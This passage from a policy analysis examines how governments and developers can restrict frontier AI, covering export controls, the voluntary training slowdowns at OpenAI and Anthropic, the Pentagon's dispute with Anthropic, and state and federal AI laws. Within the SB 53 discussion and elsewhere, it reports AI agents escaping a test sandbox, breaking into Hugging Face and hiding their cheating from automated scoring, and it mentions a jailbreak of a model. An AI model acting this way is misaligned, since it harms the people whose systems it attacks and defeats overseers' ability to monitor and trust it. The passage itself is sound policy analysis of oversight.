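This is a crude way to limit capabilities. The rules don't single out any dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens, and a developer short of chips can train for longer or find more efficient methods. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, because the department has long held that remote use of a computer is not an export.

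### What the controls have done to China

By at least one important measure, China still has far less computing power than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a training run that took one month on Colossus 2 would take more than 14 months at the Chinese site.

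The estimate compares only two sites, and a Chinese developer could use several at once. Still, Epoch AI's explanation fits what the controls were supposed to do. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the export controls failed. They say Chinese models are now at or near the frontier, at a fraction of the cost, because the restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

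The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence about capability, since customers may choose a model because it is cheap. The controls may have had an effect even if the gap is narrowing, because China might have caught up sooner with unlimited Nvidia chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If so, the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from reaching a dangerous ability soon after American developers do.

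Changes in government policy have also weakened the evidence. The United States approved limited exports of the H200, an Nvidia chip better than those Chinese companies could buy at home. China's government then discouraged its developers from buying it, to help Chinese chipmakers, so part of the country's chip shortage now results from its own policy.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues that no level of export control works well. Strict controls, he says, encourage other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites, while loose controls let the technology reach China and Russia through smuggling or careless sales.

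### Why American developers remain free

Export controls on chips do not cover domestic sales, so an American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford. The controls may even help it by keeping Chinese customers from competing for the same supply. They therefore slow companies that are behind without limiting those with the most capable models. Allocation orders under the Defense Production Act could in theory ration chips at home, but no president has tried this.

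Export controls might still make it easier for the United States to slow down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the country should do so and seek safety agreements with China, while keeping the controls. On this view, a lead over China gives American companies time to work on safety without falling behind.

How much that time helps depends on how long safety work will take. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Even on Amodei's more hopeful view, chip controls only give American companies an opportunity to slow down, and something else has to make them take it.

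### The rule that briefly listed model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended chip controls to most of the world, with few restrictions for 18 close allies, caps on chip imports for most other countries, and the tightest controls for countries such as China.

It also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Developers would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to many foreign destinations if they had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold for its reporting requirement.

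Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

If the rule had survived, it might have reduced theft by making developers more careful about where they stored their weights. It would not have limited how capable models became, because a developer could still have trained a model with 10^27 operations, or 10^30, and used it freely domestically.

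The rule would also have covered fewer models as freely available ones improved. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. This made sense because keeping a weaker model secret achieves little once a stronger one is free. But it meant that a single developer could lift the controls on many of its competitors' models by releasing the weights of a leading model.

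### The exception for published software

The exemption for open-weight models follows a general principle of US export law. The Export Administration Regulations don't usually cover software or data that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. LawAI concludes that the government generally can't use these rules to stop people from publishing free and open-source software.

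Export law gives officials more power over a model that a company can still withdraw than over one whose weights have been published. If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights online on June 9, 2026, instead of selling access, the Commerce Department would have had little legal basis for sending a letter about them when officials learned of the jailbreak. A letter would also have achieved little, because thousands of people might already have had copies, and anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

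Officials may have a short period in which to act. Posting non-public data to the internet can itself count as an export, so the department might argue that a letter sent before publication applies to weights that are still secret. It could also try to narrow the exception. The Regulations already control some published encryption software, which is a precedent for treating one kind of software differently. Either approach would probably lead to a free-speech lawsuit, and officials would have to know about the release beforehand.

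### Models already released or built abroad

The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any company can download and run on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a deliberate answer to the American order. The Commerce Department had put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. The listing could make American chips harder to get, but Z.ai still built the model and gave it away.

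American officials could use emergency economic powers to ban American businesses from using a model like this, as the Commerce Department did with the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. They could also press websites to stop hosting the weights. If the developer were American, victims could sue it for negligence. These measures might reduce ordinary use or discourage the next release, but a criminal who already has a copy can ignore them. Once criminals have copies, most of the useful work is defensive, such as fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

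The Chinese government has much more power over models built in China. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025. The review includes political censorship and doesn't necessarily test for the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

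On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It is narrower in this respect than the American order against Anthropic, which barred foreigners from using the models at all.

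The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Depending on how officials apply it, that licensing might let Beijing stop a dangerous open-weight model before its release. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Like the American controls, the draft governs exports, so a Chinese developer could still train a model of any capability for use at home.

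### OpenAI's slower training

Two American companies slowed development in 2026, although no publicly known law or court order required them to. OpenAI slowed first. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused many research jobs in which a model could run code or reach the internet, then moved them one by one to more secure systems.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It would therefore slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

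OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, gives the most detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company looked for better evidence that its models behaved as intended. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

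OpenAI gave two reasons for these measures, the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible abilities, and mentioned no legal demand.

State attorneys general had been pressing OpenAI that month, but the timing is only weak evidence that they caused the slowdown. Their August letter asked for a halt to hacking tests, not to training. Alabama announced its investigation six days after OpenAI announced the slowdown, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so the investigation can't explain the decision. OpenAI didn't answer a question about when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), so it may have started before the states' letter.

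OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* better explains the Astra measures. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI adopted that version of the framework in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53. The statute gave OpenAI another reason to follow the rule, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

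Legal pressure could still have mattered indirectly. A company can slow down partly because it expects to be forced to later. OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public and knew that another escape could bring lawsuits and worse settlement terms. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) also links the timing of the slowdown to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action.

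### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

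Anthropic took separate steps at other stages. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Anthropic's case shows less sign of legal pressure than OpenAI's. The FTC was investigating Anthropic, and the NSA had reportedly asked it to pause cryptography research, but neither is publicly known to have asked for a delay in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, warns in general terms that outside forces sometimes push Anthropic into decisions in non-obvious ways. Without evidence that this happened here, Amodei's account is the best available explanation.

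Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, employee-like access to its models, so they may be able to tell whether the delay was real.

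### How little a delay may postpone

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Its staff can keep improving their training methods, using existing models to help. When pretraining starts in January, it will benefit from that work and make up most of the lost time. This is also why annawang would let further training continue during a waiting period. If training were blocked, better methods would accumulate and lead to a larger jump afterwards.

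Repeated delays to internal use may have more effect. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei has suggested a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The delays add up if developers must wait before using each new model to help build the next one. The table gives the estimated effects of both kinds of delay.

| Measure | Estimate by | What it postpones | Median or modelled delay |
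|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

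*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that even these waits achieve little because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one. Its estimates don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development. If AI contributes less to research than that model assumes, the waits could have quite different effects. Still, the estimated delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes a slower pace could provide.

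Even a short delay can be valuable if the developer uses it well. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes restraining capabilities from making progress on safety, meaning the ability to develop a given level of capability safely. Anthropic's delay does very little to restrain capabilities, but six weeks might be enough to fix a weakness that would let a spy copy the next model. But no outside authority set the standard that Anthropic must meet before it resumes, and Amodei has said only that the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

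## Whether stretched powers survive courts and changes of government

A developer can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. A government order is harder to ignore, but it may not last either. Judges can strike it down if officials have stretched an old statute too far, and a new president can usually withdraw it without a vote in Congress. This is a serious weakness against catastrophic risk because nobody knows which future model will be dangerous, and a safeguard helps only if it is in force when that model arrives.

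### How judges read old statutes

For forty years, federal judges usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given an agency. If the Commerce Department argued that a customer in Paris receives an export by using a model on an American server, it would have to convince the judge that this is the best reading of the law, not just a reasonable one.

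Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions with huge economic or political consequences. In 2022, the Supreme Court rejected an environmental agency's plan to move power companies away from coal, because the agency had relied on vague wording in a provision it rarely used.

Using the Defense Production Act to require a licence for every frontier model would have similar problems. The requirement would affect some of the country's most valuable companies, the Act doesn't mention AI licences, and no president has used it that way. A section 705 survey would be much safer, because the Act expressly lets officials demand information. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies would need new legislation to run an approval system for AI models. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants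 far stricter controls on AI, so this conclusion isn't wishful thinking.

Some government and court actions avoid these tests. The major questions doctrine limits federal agencies, but not a state attorney general enforcing state law or a jury awarding damages. Export controls are also unusually hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge agencies. A developer could still argue that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority, but those claims are harder to win.

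### The tariff ruling

In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had used the Act, one of the laws that might support AI controls, to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country.

All six agreed on the basic reading. The Act lets a president restrict foreign transactions, but it doesn't mention tariffs. Tariffs raise money, and the Constitution gives that power to Congress.

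The six justices who rejected the tariffs disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. No majority therefore endorsed using the doctrine against emergency powers, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes it as "more tenuous" after the ruling. This does little to protect an official with a novel legal theory, since three justices rejected the tariffs without needing the doctrine.

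The ruling leaves the Act's ordinary uses intact. A president can still block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, including by requiring licences. LawAI's suggestion that developers undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad fits that power far better than tariffs did. A president who charged developers a fee on foreign sales would probably lose in court, because the fee would raise revenue.

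The evaluations would still be a new use of the Act. Three justices rejected the tariffs partly because no president had imposed any under the Act in about half a century. But Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, had written in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. An order meant to keep a dangerous model from foreign terrorists might therefore have a reasonable chance in court.

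### When an order restrains speech

Free-speech law can defeat a government order even if Congress clearly authorised it. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. Whether this protects AI developers depends partly on whether courts treat a model as speech.

Courts came closest to this question in the 1990s, when export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge held in 1996 that its source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend that protection to object code. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided.

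Courts split in other encryption cases. The government let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the restriction on the disk. In 2000 a different appeals court sided with Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, and held that the First Amendment protects source code, a question the Supreme Court never settled.

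Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights resemble object code, because computers use them and people can't read them. But researchers often publish weights for others to study, and a federal appeals court held in 2001 that even object code can be speech. The same court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Officials could defend a restriction on dangerous weights in the same way, so a developer might lose even after proving that weights are speech.

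Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a system in which the government approves models before release, provided that the system has procedural safeguards. Since 1965, the Supreme Court has required film censorship systems to provide quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic offered neither, which would have weakened the government's case if a court had treated the models as speech.

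A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. If the NSA turned its reported request to pause cryptography research into an order not to publish, it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. A judge might also block instructions for making a pathogen, but the danger from a general method for training better models would be harder to prove.

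### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Courts have reviewed the government's use of one stretched power against a frontier developer, Anthropic. The Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

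In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

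The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let officials exclude a supplier whose products someone might use to sabotage government systems.

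Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under the 2018 law.

### Two courts, two results

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban on March 26, then ruled both unlawful on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this risk means covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

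Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The timing supported her view that the security rationale was a pretext. The day after the department finalised the designation, the official who had written its justification told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude.

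The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on the 2018 law, refusing in April to suspend that designation and upholding it 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic said it couldn't switch Claude off remotely, but the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

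Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points although Congress had described different threats. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the department against the California decision, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of critical technology.

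The two rulings can coexist, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, but it can't stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in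 favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Unless the full court reverses it, the September ruling is good evidence that a stretched power can survive a legal challenge. The government benefited from the 2018 law's broad wording and from the fact that the department was choosing products for its own systems, where judges give officials wide freedom. The same reading might let a later administration exclude a developer with poor security, on the theory that a foreign spy could manipulate its models. But excluding a company from defence work doesn't stop it from selling a dangerous model to everyone else.

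The designation also pressured Anthropic to remove safeguards. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a national-security label.

### How long executive measures last

Even if no court strikes down a measure, it lasts only as long as officials want to keep it. The table shows what happened to six federal measures that affected AI companies.

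| Measure | Began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips for China | October 2022 | Still in force, though weaker |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | A new president revoked it after 15 months |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024 | Still in force after renegotiation |
| FTC order against Rytr | December 2024 | The FTC set it aside after a year |
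| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | A new administration dropped it after four months |
| Export order against Anthropic | June 2026 | The Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days |

The two measures that survived a change of president either targeted a foreign rival or had the companies' consent, while the three that ended after a change of leadership had imposed requirements on American companies. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a compulsory testing order for American developers would be vulnerable after an election.

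Statutes last much longer. The FTC's main law dates from 1914, the Defense Production Act from 1950 and the emergency powers law from 1977. Congress can repeal a statute only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that some legal challenges that could defeat a regulation would not work against a statute. But an agency can update its rules more easily, which is useful when a rule depends on a measure that may soon become outdated, such as computing power.

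This comparison is somewhat unfair to executive measures, because a list of old statutes leaves out the ones Congress repealed. An old statute also provides little protection if officials stop using it, as they did with section 705 for AI safety reports.

A rule that seems unlikely to last can also be weak while it is in force. If a developer needs two years to build a more secure data centre and expects the next president to drop the security requirement, it has a reason to do the minimum and wait.

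### Orders that need to last only weeks

In an emergency, an order may not need to survive for long. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and an official delays its release while software companies spend four weeks fixing them. If a judge strikes down the order in the fifth week, the order will already have prevented much of the harm. A short delay would help less with a model that can design pathogens, because it would be just as dangerous in the fifth week unless its developer had improved the safeguards.

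Courts often take longer than that. The government collected more than $200 billion under the emergency tariffs before the Supreme Court rejected them, according to The Regulatory Review. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. A judge might reason similarly about an order to hold back a model that could help terrorists. But courts can move quickly. Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors within a month.

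Companies may also comply without suing, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6 and Anthropic did over the June export order. But Anthropic sued ten days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures in February. Those measures put billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk, and it could have avoided them only by giving up limits it considered essential. The export order was easier to settle quickly. Officials can therefore probably get a short pause from most developers, but they should expect a lawsuit if they try to impose a lasting limit on what a company can build.

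Acting quickly and without review also has drawbacks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that AI companies could not have foreseen the June order or adjusted their conduct to avoid it. Emergency orders depend on early warning, so testing has to begin before the emergency.

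## Whether a new statute would reach further

A new law from Congress, which many critics of existing powers want, would help only if it did something those powers can't. Three American states and the European Union already have laws written for frontier developers. The state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, and none of them lets an official block a release.

### What the existing frontier laws require

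California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of any risks they have found from internal use. But the law doesn't require particular tests or set a passing result, so a developer could comply by publishing weak standards and following them.

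New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

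The EU AI Act goes further. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

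| Law | Testing | Publication | Audit | Incident reports | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer's framework promises | Yes | No | Within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Only what the framework promises | Yes | No | Within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only what the framework promises | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | Yes | No |
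| EU AI Act | Yes | Limited; most documents go to regulators | No general yearly audit | Yes | They can restrict or recall a model in Europe |

Providers don't need European approval before releasing a model, and a recall in Europe would not stop Americans from using it. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover one that an American developer keeps for its own staff.

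The state laws are weaker partly because politicians removed the strongest provisions. State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but the final law does not contain it. Legislation can reach further than these laws do, but a legislature may not pass the version that critics have in mind.

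### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

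The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour.

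OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was known to have died or been hurt, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

Deception is the only category that requires no injury or damage. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. California might have disputed this because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Investigators also later found that the agents had tried to hide their cheating from the automated scoring. But the state would still have had to show that this behaviour revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

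A broader reporting duty might have helped before the attack. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours to report the escapes it saw in late May, officials would have had several weeks to ask why the evaluation was still running. Under SB 53, they could learn of an escape only if OpenAI chose to tell them or someone was hurt.

Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, though he doesn't think the work is finished.

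### Executive power without rules

Since June 2026, another argument for legislation has been that the president already has power over frontier models and needs rules for using it. People with quite different politics made versions of this argument after the export order against Anthropic.

Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. This case for a statute doesn't depend on the order being unlawful, since Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis. Rozenshtein leaves open whether the country should have a licensing system at all.

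The Center for American Progress is more willing to give the president new authority. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries more about secret and partisan use of the same power. For example, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and exclude the Democrats. The center suggests that Congress may need to grant a clear, temporary power to restrict models. It wants such restrictions to be subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whichever law a president uses to impose them.

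The Cato Institute argues that under the rule of law, people should be able to know the rules and adjust their behaviour before officials enforce them, and officials should act only with clear authority. Cato adds that officials should treat similar cases alike, which would mean sending letters to other developers whose models had similar hacking abilities. It wants Congress to pass a framework that constrains these decisions, but it does not ask for a particular new power.

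The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more doubtful that export law can work for hosted software at all. Officials can track a physical product by its serial number and inspect the warehouse, but for a hosted model they often have only an account form and an email address. An American user could also forward the answers to someone abroad. R Street wants "durable and predictable" frameworks but does not ask Congress to let officials restrict models.

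The Commerce Department could address some of these complaints without a new statute by publishing criteria for its letters and applying them to every developer. But a later Secretary could withdraw the criteria. Developers would also still have trouble challenging a letter, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, and only Congress can remove that exemption.

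### What the FRONTIER Act would let officials stop

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of the most detailed proposals for frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

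The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Power over development and internal use would fill the largest gap in existing law.

A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding each time to renew it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

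The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of harm on roughly the scale in SB 53. The Secretary could therefore argue that only the risk has to exist now, and that the harm could be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

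The bill would also give officials better evidence. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, concludes that a model breaking out of its test environment would count. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. The verifier would assess risks from internal use as well as from released models, and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

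However, the bill does not directly penalise a developer for a bad assessment. It fines developers for refusing access or misrepresenting the response to an assessment, and leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when they must fix a problem. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI wants the government to set standards that models must meet before release. The EU's requirement that developers reduce systemic risks comes closer to this than any of the state laws.

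The FRONTIER Act could also weaken some existing protections. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the new procedure, so they could no longer use export letters for that purpose. States could not impose their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for frontier risks, which would displace much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. General consumer and injury law would still apply. If the limits on states took effect immediately, coverage could lapse while developers took up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. ARI argues that Congress should leave state laws alone unless the federal law meets strong minimum conditions.

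### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been law when Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak of Fable, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order on a preliminary finding. He would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. He would also have had to state the conditions for lifting the order, which he did not do in his actual letter.

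Under the bill, the order could have covered Americans and Anthropic's own staff. It could also have been narrower, because the bill allows restrictions aimed at particular users, particular purposes or missing safeguards. For example, Lutnick might have told Anthropic to block certain coding requests until it improved its filters, and left the rest of Fable online.

He would probably have struggled with the evidence. Anthropic said that the jailbreak revealed only simple, known software flaws, which is far short of a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But Anthropic's strongest reply, that other companies' models found the same flaws, would have been less useful. The bill excludes risks from information available elsewhere only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Without that limit, every developer could excuse a dangerous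 answer by pointing to a competitor's model. Anthropic would have done better to show that the flaws were already public.

### Other proposals before Congress

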